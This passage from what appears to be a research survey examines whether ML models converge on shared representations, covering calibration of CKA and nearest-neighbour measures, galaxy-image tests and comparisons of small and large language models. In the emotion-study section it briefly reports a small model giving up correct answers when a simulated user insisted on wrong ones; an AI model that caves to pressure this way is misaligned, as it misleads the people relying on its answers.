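Models might instead have similar representations because they learned from the same material. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, along with Wikipedia and collections of books. To test whether shared material makes representations more similar, they trained pairs of networks with the same design and controlled how much the two networks' training had in common.

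One set of experiments varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common, from none to all. The networks were image classifiers, autoencoders (which learn to compress and reconstruct images) and small GPT-style language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. CKA generally rose with the overlap, even on test data of a kind that neither network had seen in training. The exceptions were among the autoencoders.

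To separate the effect of tasks from that of data, Li and colleagues made images that each contained a shape, a digit and a colour. All the networks saw the same images, but pairs of networks differed in how much their tasks overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. CKA tended to rise with the overlap.

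This gives some support to the argument from tasks. But the number of tasks rose along with the overlap, since each network learned one attribute at the lowest level and three at the highest. The experiment therefore can't show whether networks converge because they learn more tasks or because they learn the same ones.

Li and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It was 0.360 between data overlap and CKA, 0.566 between task overlap and CKA, and 0.747 when both kinds of overlap rose together. The ranking is tentative because the figure for tasks comes from a different set of images and only one type of network. Two of the image collections were exceptions when both kinds of overlap rose together, with CKA on familiar kinds of images higher when the networks had less in common. All the models were small, so the size of the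 effect in today's large language models is unknown.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from three families trained on the same corpus, with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. Nearest-neighbour overlap grew with size. In other comparisons, similarity could rise with size because larger models share more of their training data than smaller ones do. That can't explain the rise among models trained on the same text, so size seems to have some effect of its own, at least in this range. The models' ability to retrieve exact details still depended on their design.

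Shared data may nevertheless determine what the models converge on. Models that fit the same text more and more closely would grow more alike whether or not the text reflects reality. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for this from four language models. Three of them reliably grouped concepts from related topics, but only one, Mistral, reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings, as would be expected if the models mostly reflect which words occur together. However, architecture family predicted similarity better than developer or data source did, which would be unexpected if data alone determined similarity.

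Some of the similarity between language models can't come from a shared model of reality. When Wu and Khosla gave their 16 models lists of invented words, the RSA score between the models was 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words and about 0.48 for natural sentences with one invented word. Invented words describe nothing, so the similarity on those lists presumably came from features such as spelling or length.

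Shared design probably also contributes to the similarity, since Usama and Chang measured high CKA between untrained networks. They also found that CKA between trained models was higher on problems the models collectively failed (0.897) than on those they solved (0.830). This result compares problems, not models, so it doesn't contradict the finding that competent vision models are more alike, but it does show that higher similarity doesn't always accompany success.

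### A test with galaxies

Astronomy can be used to check whether models converge on something real, because astronomers have separate measurements of what the pictures show. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxy images from three surveys and on spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. Most of the models were trained mainly on everyday images or text. The largest, a version of PaliGemma 2, has 28 billion parameters.

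The researchers measured how well a linear formula applied to each model's representations could recover a galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance), its mass and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger models generally did better. They then compared the models' representations using calibrated versions of CKA and mKNN, which correct each score by comparing it with scores from shuffled inputs.

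They made 96 comparisons in which the Platonic hypothesis predicts that similarity will rise with size. In some, they tested whether two models of neighbouring sizes in a family have more similar representations when both are larger. In others, they tested whether a larger model represents the same galaxies more similarly when they are observed through two different instruments. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose in 60 of the 96, or 62 per cent, compared with the half expected by chance. CKA showed no significant trend.

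The DINOv3 family went against the trend, with similarity rising in only 9 of its 27 comparisons. Its smaller models were trained to imitate a fixed model of 6.7 billion parameters. The larger of these generally matched that model more closely and models from other families less, even though they recovered the physical properties just as well or better. Growth can therefore make a model more similar to one particular model and less similar to others. In PaliGemma, only the language part grows while the vision part stays the same size, and the largest version recovered less of the physics than the smaller ones.

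The similarity of representations depended more on how well a model captured the physics than on its size. Within families, the correlation between this ability and nearest-neighbour overlap was about 0.7. Models that captured the physics better also represented a galaxy more similarly across instruments, even with parameter count held constant.

In 21 pairs of models, they also removed the directions that encode the three physical properties. Similarity fell in every pair, but not when they removed random directions. This is good evidence that some of the agreement is about the galaxies themselves, which the scores for Wikipedia captions could not establish. It also makes the role of size less direct than it appeared in an earlier version of the study, where Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported simply that similarity generally increases with model capacity.

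### The distance between small and large models

If strong models have similar representations and weak ones each differ in their own way, then most weak models must also differ from the strong ones. Otherwise, many weak models would be very close to the strong ones and therefore close to each other. Huh and colleagues similarly expect a representation with less information to match a richer one only up to a limit, which depends partly on the capacity of each model.

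The Platonic hypothesis is therefore an awkward basis for arguing that large models are continuous with earlier ones, because it predicts a gap between the representations of small and large models, at least where the small ones are less competent. Missing detail alone could account for that gap, though.

Rising similarity to a vision model doesn't close this gap. Suppose a small language model shares one neighbour in ten with a vision model, for an mKNN of 0.10, and a large language model has an mKNN of 0.16. Out of every ten neighbours, the small model has nine that the vision model lacks, and the large model has more than eight. The two language models could share nearly all of these, for an overlap of 0.94 with each other. They could also share none of them, and even the neighbours that each shares with the vision model could be different, for an overlap of 0. Similarity to the vision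 model would rise by the same amount in both cases.

Borrell and colleagues compared each model with the next size up in its family, which bears more directly on the question. But small changes can add up. If each step in size replaces one of an input's ten nearest neighbours, every model has an overlap of 0.9 with the next, but after ten steps all the original neighbours could be gone. Researchers have to compare a small model directly with a large one to find out whether they represent things the same way.

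## Is the rise in similarity real or a product of the measurement?

Larger models usually have wider representations, meaning more numbers in each vector, and more layers. Either difference can raise a similarity score without the representations becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues explained how both effects arise, devised a correction and applied it to the comparison between vision and language models that supports the Platonic hypothesis. Other researchers have since debated how much of the hypothesis the corrected results still support.

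### How width inflates CKA

CKA compares two tables of dot products, one from each model. The diagonal of each table holds each vector's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors of unrelated inputs tend to be almost perpendicular, so the entries off the diagonal are small by comparison. Two models with nothing in common therefore still produce similar-looking tables, and the matching diagonals raise their CKA score.

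Gröger and colleagues prove that this chance level grows with *d*/*n*, the width divided by the number of inputs. In the simplest case, where both models have width *d* and the inputs vary equally in every direction, it is about *d*/(*d* + *n*). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score 0.43 if both had width 768 and 0.80 if both had width 4,096. With 100,000 inputs, the wider pair would score 0.04. In real models the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level.

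Width also inflates the score of models that do have something in common. If *c* is the CKA that two models of width *d* would have with an unlimited supply of inputs, their measured CKA on *n* inputs is, in the simplest case, about (*d* + *nc*)/(*d* + *n*). This approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever *c* is. Suppose *c* is 0.40 for two models of width 1,024 and 0.10 for two models of width 4,096. On 1,024 inputs, the measured CKA would be 0.70 for the narrow pair and 0.82 for the wide pair, even though the wide models have less in common.

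Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), does not depend on width. RSA also stays near zero for unrelated representations, but Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does.

The effect also appears with real data. Gröger and colleagues ran two families of vision models, whose members differ mainly in width, on the same 1,024 images. The wider the two models in a pair, the higher their CKA by chance, with a correlation of 0.88.

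### How depth favours large models

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so Huh and colleagues kept the highest score from any pair of layers. This favours deep models because they have more pairs to compare, and the highest of many chance scores is usually higher than the highest of a few.

Gröger and colleagues put a limit on the advantage. If the chance scores have an average of μ and a spread of at most σ, the highest of *M* scores is on average no more than

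μ + *C*σ√(ln *M*)

where *C* is a constant. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while a model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768. The square root rises from about 2.23 to 2.58, so the limit on the excess over μ is 16 per cent higher for the deeper models. The true excess may be smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar representations and their scores are not independent.

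Depth alone has a modest effect on the highest similarity score expected by chance, but it adds to the effect of width. Wider models have a higher chance score at each pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs from which the highest score is taken. In a simulation with unrelated random vectors, the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

### Calibration by shuffling

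To estimate what two models would score by chance, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle the rows of one model's representations, where each row represents one input. Before the shuffle, row 12 might represent a photograph of a bridge in the vision model and the photograph's caption in the language model. After the language model's rows are shuffled, the photograph might share a row with a caption about a violin. Shuffling preserves each model's width and how it arranges its inputs relative to one another, but removes the correspondence between the two arrangements.

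They compute the score for the shuffled table, repeat this 200 times and add the real score to the list. The threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores, which leaves about 5 per cent above it. The calibrated score is

(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ)

where *s* is the real score, or 0 if *s* does not exceed τ. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

This correction can make a trend disappear. If a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.25, its calibrated score is 0.20. If a large model has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is also 0.20.

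When a study reports the best score among many layers, the correction must also account for that choice. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all of one model's layers, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. They repeat this with new shuffles and set the threshold from the resulting highest scores.

In simulations, no more than about 5 per cent of unrelated pairs got a calibrated score above zero. The results also closely matched those of debiased CKA, an existing version of the score that uses a formula to remove the contribution of the diagonal. But calibration removes only the similarity that arises by chance. If two models both put long captions near other long captions, shuffling destroys that agreement, so calibration leaves it in the score.

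### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Platonic comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on the original 1,024 captioned images. The largest language model has 65 billion parameters. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
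|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but still positive. All 204 pairs were also more similar than chance would explain, by both CKA and nearest neighbours. So the vision and language models have something in common, but calibration weakened the evidence that they have more in common as language models improve.

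Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that counts only very short distances. Its score was close to 1 for every pair of models before calibration and about 0 afterwards. So the vision and language models agreed to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are.

On this basis they propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Aristotle's account of relations in the *Categories*. It holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods as they become more capable. Models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one but not the reverse. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, this weaker convergence does not justify conclusions about a single structure of reality.

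### Why the size of the collection matters

In the comparison above, ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, of up to 15 million. With *k* = 10, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

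With a fixed number of neighbours, the test becomes more demanding as the collection grows. For a photograph of a parked car, there may be only a few other cars among 1,024 varied images, so both models' ten nearest neighbours will include them along with some other vehicles. Among 15 million images there are thousands of cars. The vision model's nearest images may then show cars in the same pose, while the language model's nearest captions mention the same make. The overlap is then zero, even though both sets are reasonable and both models match the photograph with other cars.

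When Koepke and colleagues instead set *k* to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours for each input. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

The rise in similarity with capability also depended on *k*, the number of nearest neighbours compared. In a collection of a million items, better language models were no closer to the vision model when *k* was 10, but they were closer when *k* was 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues therefore object to the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that, with only 1,024 inputs, the neighbourhoods that still matched after calibration were coarse.

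Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data had much higher overlap in the large collections. OpenLLaMA 3B and OpenLLaMA 13B, for example, were among the pairs whose overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The measure therefore does not produce the collapse for every pair of models. Even so, Wu and Khosla found that on ordinary web text, language models' representations agree much less about the closest sentences than about sentences in general.

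Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions caused the disagreement between vision and language models by giving the language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from the ImageNet collection. Longer descriptions raised the similarity, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. The similarity between vision and language models was then 83 to 92 per cent of that between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA.

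The two measures differ so much because the representations agree mostly along a few directions of large variation, and CKA gives those directions most of the weight. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions of each representation, RSA between vision and language models reached 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added directions were not just noise, since models of the same kind agreed on them. So a vision model and a language model can have a high CKA because they share a few broad distinctions, even if they arrange the finer ones differently.

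### Recent models fall off the trend

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in newer models. They fitted a line relating the older language models' test scores to their similarity to DINOv2, then extended it to newer models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one test. If the trend had continued, the newer models would have been more similar to DINOv2 as well as better at the tests.

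On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the similarity levelled off. The line predicted the newer models' similarity with an R² between −1.75 and −0.58, which means that guessing their average every time would have been more accurate. Leaving out models with additional training to follow instructions or to reason gave the same result.

The trend partly continued when they measured capability by common-sense reasoning (R² = 0.30) or by the prediction of Wikipedia text (R² = 0.49). These tasks are closer to what language models do in training. But the trend continued only when they measured similarity by nearest neighbours, not by calibrated CKA or RSA.

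The levelling off might be due to the limits of the vision model, which stayed the same while the language models improved. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern with four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely. They did not test newer families of vision models in the same way, so improving both the language and vision models could still bring their representations closer.

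### Shared structure without shared distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and ignores how far apart they are, while CKA uses the whole collection and depends on those distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison cannot show which of these two differences explains why one trend remained after calibration and the other did not.

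To separate them, the study uses a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects every input with the smallest total length. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

For example, the four words used earlier (cat, dog, truck and car) are at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line in model A, and at 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5 in model B. In both models the shortest network links cat to dog, dog to truck, and truck to car, so the overlap is 1. But the link from dog to truck is four times as long as the one from cat to dog in A, and only one and a half times as long in B.

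Across the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, the overlap between trees rose with capacity after calibration, much as nearest-neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The study then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour when the two models disagreed about its length, using the weight

exp(−|ln(length in A/length in B)|/τ)

after putting both models' distances on a common scale. Here τ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates, and is unrelated to the threshold used in calibration. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model, it has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

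At τ = 0.1, the calibrated scores fell to 39 per cent of their original level for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. At τ = 0.01, both were below 6 per cent. Some fall was inevitable because a smaller τ lowers the score of every imperfect match. More importantly, both scores also rose less steeply with model size. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

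### An ordering of the measures

Shi and colleagues respond to all of these studies, arguing that much of the apparent conflict arises because the tests differ in strictness. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second.

The strictest test requires two models to agree on every distance. The next allows one model's distances to be a constant multiple of the other's, which is enough for a CKA of 1. The third requires only that both models put all the distances in the same order. Of the two weaker tests below it, one compares the set of nearest neighbours for each input and the other compares the spanning trees. Passing one of these two doesn't guarantee passing the other. For example, models A and B have the same tree, but truck has a different nearest neighbour in each.

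The Platonic hypothesis claims that models come to agree on the distances between data points, but its best-known evidence measures whether they agree on which points are neighbours. Neighbour overlap can rise while CKA stays flat, because models can come to agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances.

Shi and colleagues also show that tree overlap adds little to neighbour overlap in practice. If no two distances are equal, a spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but there was no established trend with size. The tree results are therefore weak evidence that models converge on the structure of the whole collection.

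Shi and colleagues largely confirm what Koepke and colleagues found about the size of the collection. As they enlarged it from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, keeping *k* at 10, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap fell more slowly between vision models and stayed almost constant between copies of one 410-million-parameter language model trained from different random starting points. When they compared neighbourhoods covering the same share of the collection, the results for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4 per cent of each other.

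The two groups mainly disagree about what the results imply. Koepke and colleagues think real convergence would require agreement on fine distinctions, so they count the lack of such agreement against the Platonic hypothesis. Shi and colleagues treat the coarse and fine results as answers to different questions. On this reading the studies don't contradict each other, but agreement on fine distinctions is still missing.

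The gap between neighbours and distances may arise because two models put all the distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Gröger and colleagues suggest that different kinds of training could have this effect, and Shi and colleagues prove that it happens in a simplified model of learning. But when they allowed for a simple change of scale and a constant shift in the pretrained models, any further order-preserving stretch accounted for a median of about 0.1 per cent of the disagreement or less, so the vision and language models did differ in which pairs were closer.

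### How calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues' main objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the calibration of the highest score among many layers. For CKA, the chance level differs from layer to layer. It depends on the effective number of dimensions, which is large when the inputs vary about equally in many directions and small when a few directions dominate. With *n* inputs, the average CKA after shuffling is

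√(*P*_A × *P*_B)/(*n* − 1)

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers.

The threshold for the highest score tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the models match best. Suppose the best match between a small language model and a vision model has a CKA of 0.50, and for a large language model it is 0.60. The chance level at the matching layers is 0.10 in both cases, but another layer has a chance level of 0.20 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one. Calibrating with these higher levels gives 0.375 for the small model and 0.333 for the large one, so similarity seems to fall. Calibrating with the chance level of the matching layers would show a rise from 0.44 to 0.56.

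The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is the same at every layer, so calibration has little effect on the order of the models. This could explain why Gröger and colleagues found a trend with this measure but not with the other.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models. A correlation of 1 means similarity rises with every increase in size.

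| Family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In LLaMA-1, calibration turned a clear rise in similarity into a clear fall. In Pythia it made almost no difference, because CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size while the threshold rose by only 0.006. In the other three families, the highest chance level rose at least as fast as CKA. For the last three families in the table, Shi and colleagues forecast the thresholds from each model's own representations before comparing the new models with any others. In Pythia, the forecasts were precise enough to predict the calibrated results of 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct.

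They also calibrated CKA at two layers chosen in advance, the middle and the last. When they prepared the data as in the original Platonic study, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best layer, and that the question of whether models converge on the structure of the whole collection remains open.

There are good reasons to doubt that this supports the Platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect rise has at least a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before choosing the highest score, but it still came out at −0.88. Using a single threshold for all the layers therefore can't fully explain the LLaMA-1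 result.

The results for debiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so the objection should not apply to it. Shi and colleagues looked at size within one family at a time, and calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06 in any of the four families. Gröger and colleagues combined all the families and ranked the models by capability, and calibration reduced the correlation between debiased CKA and capability from 0.65 to −0.01. The difference in method may explain the different results, but neither study tests this.

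Even the way the data are prepared can reverse a trend. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large numbers in the vectors before scaling each vector to the same length. With the cap, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap, after subtracting the average score for shuffled inputs. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids the problem of width, but its rise in the BLOOMZ family still depended on capping a few extreme values.

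### What this means for the argument from smooth convergence

If Gröger and colleagues are right about CKA, a smooth curve of uncorrected scores can't support continuity. Width and depth usually increase together from one model size to the next, so the part of the score that comes from chance will also tend to rise steadily. That rise could hide a fall in real similarity, as in the example where the measured CKA rose from 0.70 to 0.82 while the true value fell from 0.40 to 0.10. Without the trend, the argument for continuity would lose one of its premises, but that wouldn't be evidence of a break.

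The Aristotelian hypothesis would restore part of that premise, but only for coarse neighbourhoods. Suppose a collection of 1,024 pictures includes eleven bridges, and two models both keep the bridges together. Each bridge's ten nearest neighbours are then the other ten bridges in both models. The overlap for those pictures is perfect, even if one model arranges the bridges by how they carry weight and the other by the colour of the sky. A large model could therefore organise bridges in a new way without changing the score. A larger collection or a smaller *k* would be more likely to reveal the change.

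If Shi and colleagues are right, researchers may yet find that CKA rises with size when they compare fixed layers. To show that it rises smoothly, they would need many more than three sizes, because a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters looks the same as a steady climb when there is no model in between. They would also need to show that the result does not depend on how they prepare the data.

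The levelling off in recent models raises a different problem. If similarity to a vision model stays the same while language models become much better at reasoning, it does not measure whatever is improving. The improvement might be a refinement of existing structure or something new, and the flat curve is compatible with both.

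## Does a small language model represent things as a large one does?

Few studies compare small language models directly with large ones, and those that do seldom go beyond 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared smaller models with Qwen2.5-32B and found that a smaller model's resemblance to it depended more on performance on a knowledge test than on size. Other studies have compared models using emotions, programming exercises, documents and long conversations.

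### The emotion study

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares how six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters represent 20 emotions and a neutral state. Each model read short passages about people who were, for example, afraid, proud or gloomy. Jeong recorded the vector at the end of each passage, averaged the vectors for each state, and subtracted the average over all 21 states. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the directions of the 21 vectors differed most. Because this choice did not depend on the other models, it avoids inflating the measured similarity by keeping the best match among many pairs of layers.

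For each model, Jeong computed the cosine of the angle between the vectors in each of the 210 pairs that 21 vectors make, then correlated one model's list of cosines with another's, which is a form of RSA. The correlation between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.919 for the versions trained to follow instructions and 0.910 for the versions without that training. Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model, had an average correlation of only 0.575 with the other five.

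These figures seem to show that a 3-billion-parameter model already arranges emotions as an 8-billion-parameter model does and that a 1-billion-parameter model does not, but both conclusions have problems.

According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 3B Llama model by pruning the 8B one, removing parts of the network and adjusting what remained. It then trained the smaller network to match the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Jeong describes the two models as sharing a lineage but trained at different times on different data, and treats their similarity as a family signature that survives a change of size. A simpler explanation is that the 3B model began as part of the 8B model. The 3B model's correlation with the 8B model is about the same as its correlation with its own version before instruction training (0.918).

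The pair does show that a model with 3 billion parameters is large enough to represent these emotions in the same arrangement as the larger model, but a small model trained from scratch might still learn a different arrangement.

The other pairs are better evidence. If we leave out Gemma and the pair of Llamas, six pairs include a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in five of these the other model has fewer than 4 billion. The correlations for these six pairs average about 0.82, and those for the three pairs in which both models have fewer than 4 billion average 0.825. So small models resembled larger ones about as much as they resembled one another, as one would expect if they all shared the same basic arrangement. Even the least similar pair, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of 0.742.

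Gemma's low score may have little to do with its size. Jeong measured the average cosine between each model's vectors for 20 unrelated sentences. A value near 1 means that the vectors all point in almost the same direction, so small numerical errors can hide the differences between emotions. Jeong recommends treating comparisons as unreliable when this value is above 0.95. Gemma's was 0.997 before instruction training and 0.982 afterwards. The earlier version had a correlation of about 0.2 with every other model, including 0.19 with its own later version, and its calculations broke down numerically in the deeper half of the network. Qwen 2.5, with only half a billion more parameters, had none of these problems. Because only one model had them, the cause could be its size, its training or the precision of the calculation.

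The high correlations also depend on how Jeong obtained the vectors. In a separate test, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote stories about the emotions, and Jeong took the vectors from the middle of the stories and changed several other settings. The correlation between the arrangements from reading and from writing was only 0.091 in Mistral and 0.355 in Llama. The arrangements from two different models reading the same passages were therefore much more similar than those from one model under the two methods. Some of the similarity between models may come from the passages, since those about fear and anxiety are likely to share words.

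A high overall correlation can also hide differences in fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla illustrate this with a simulation of 20 points in five groups. When two representations had the groups in the same places but the members within each group shuffled, RSA was 0.93 over all pairs of points and −0.16 over the nearest pairs. Similarly, two models could both represent sadness as far from joy, while one places gloom closer to brooding and the other places it closer to despair.

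Models that arrange emotions similarly can still behave differently. The arrangements in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.813, but when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up its correct answer in eight of ten cases and Llama in two.

### Comparing layers across sizes

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary for each layer of a model, from which it can approximately reconstruct the layer's representations, and then compares the dictionaries of different models. It compared copies of GPT-2 small with copies of GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters. The copies of each size had started training from different random weights. Copies of the same size had more similar dictionaries than copies of different sizes. Kornblith and colleagues found much the same in small image networks of different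 widths. This is good evidence that size, or the design that goes with it, changes what a model learns, but the change could still be one of degree.

At a larger scale, *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers ran both models on material from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, and computed CKA between each of the smaller model's 32 layers and each of the larger model's 40. The scores were high, and they were highest between layers at about the same relative depth.

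The order of the matches is more informative than the size of the scores. The vectors have 4,096 numbers in one model and 5,120 in the other, and the comparison doesn't correct for chance. With only one vector per exercise, two unrelated models of these widths could score above 0.9 in the simplest case. Using many vectors from each exercise would lower that figure. But width tends to raise the scores for all pairs of layers, so it doesn't easily explain why the best matches follow the order of the layers. The two models probably do process the exercises in similar stages. This is weak evidence about much smaller models, because the larger Llama has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one.

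The largest models in any of these comparisons have 70 and 72 billion parameters. Usama and Chang added them to check their finding that models' representations are more alike on problems most models fail than on problems most models solve. With the large models included, the CKA scores were 0.901 and 0.839, respectively. The gap of 0.062 was close to the 0.067 found for models of up to 14 billion parameters. However, the scores are averages over pairs of models, so they don't show whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters resembles one with 72 billion. Shi and colleagues compared each size of Pythia model with vision models and not with the other sizes, so their results don't show whether small and large language models are alike either.

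### Passing knowledge from a large model to a small one

Gu and colleagues mainly wanted to transfer abilities from the 13B model to the 7B one. Copying weights directly works poorly, because the same weights can have different functions in different networks. They therefore used the vocabulary, which both models share, as a common reference.

They calculated a vector in each model that corresponds to predicting each of the 32,000 word fragments in the vocabulary. They described a representation in the large model by how strongly it points towards each of that model's vectors, then combined the small model's vectors in the same proportions to get a target representation. They trained the small model one layer at a time to reproduce the relations among the target representations, and to make the same predictions as the large model.

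| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.20 | 50.30 | 52.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.07 | 19.21 | 20.55 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.05 | 17.34 | 18.75 |
| MBPP (programming) | 17.80 | 18.78 | 19.20 |

The training closed 70 per cent of the gap, to the nearest percentage point, on every test. This is surprisingly uniform for such different tests, and the results come from a single run, so they need replication.

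Transfer worked less well when the large model was much better than the small one. CodeLlama-13B-Python, which had extra training on code, scored 47.56 on HumanEval. Training the 7B model to imitate it raised the 7B model's score from 14.05 to 20.12, closing 18 per cent of the gap. With WizardCoder-13B-Python, another programming model, the same method closed 13 per cent. Gu and colleagues suggest that short training can't reproduce such extensive specialisation. The small model might also lack the capacity, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

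Even complete success would be weak evidence that the two models were alike to begin with. Training changed the small model's weights, so it may have acquired something it previously lacked. The results show that a smaller model can be taught some of what the large one does.

### Evidence of differences

*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) studied 27 text embedding models, which are contextual models that turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. The largest of known size has 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran the models on 11 collections of documents and measured the overall shape of each resulting cloud of vectors, including how many dimensions it effectively occupies and how tightly its points cluster.

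The researchers sorted the models into three groups by parameter count: fewer than 0.5 billion, 0.5 to 3 billion, and more than 3 billion. Models in the same group had more similar shapes than models in different groups, and the smallest and largest models differed most.

This does not show that small and large models disagree about which texts are alike. Shuffling the vectors among the documents would leave the shape of the cloud unchanged, even though a text about cats might then have the vector of a text about taxes. Some of the measures also depend on the width of the vectors, which ranges from 384 numbers in the smallest models to 4,096 in the largest. Rottach and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large models to differences in transformer design. In their main results, model family mattered more than size, and a comparison using CKA gave a similar pattern.

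Earlier work also found a difference between small and large image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2021) used CKA to compare the layers within each network. In very wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright square on the chart. Smaller networks trained on the same images lacked this "block structure".

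The block also appeared in smaller networks when the researchers reduced the amount of training data. It therefore depended on a network's size relative to its data, which weakens the case for a qualitative break. Later work traced the high similarity scores to a few dominant inputs. The block differed from one large network to another, while layers outside it were often similar across sizes.

### Representations that shift during a conversation

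One difference between small and large language models appears only when the models read a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 models represent true and false answers. They gave a model a question, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, followed by either "yes" or "no", and recorded the model's vector for the answer. They trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors for true answers from those for false ones.

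They measured how well the classifier separates the answers to a set of questions by adding up, over all the questions,

φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)

where φ is the classifier's score for how true an answer appears from its vector. If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the total. If the two scores are reversed, it subtracts 3.

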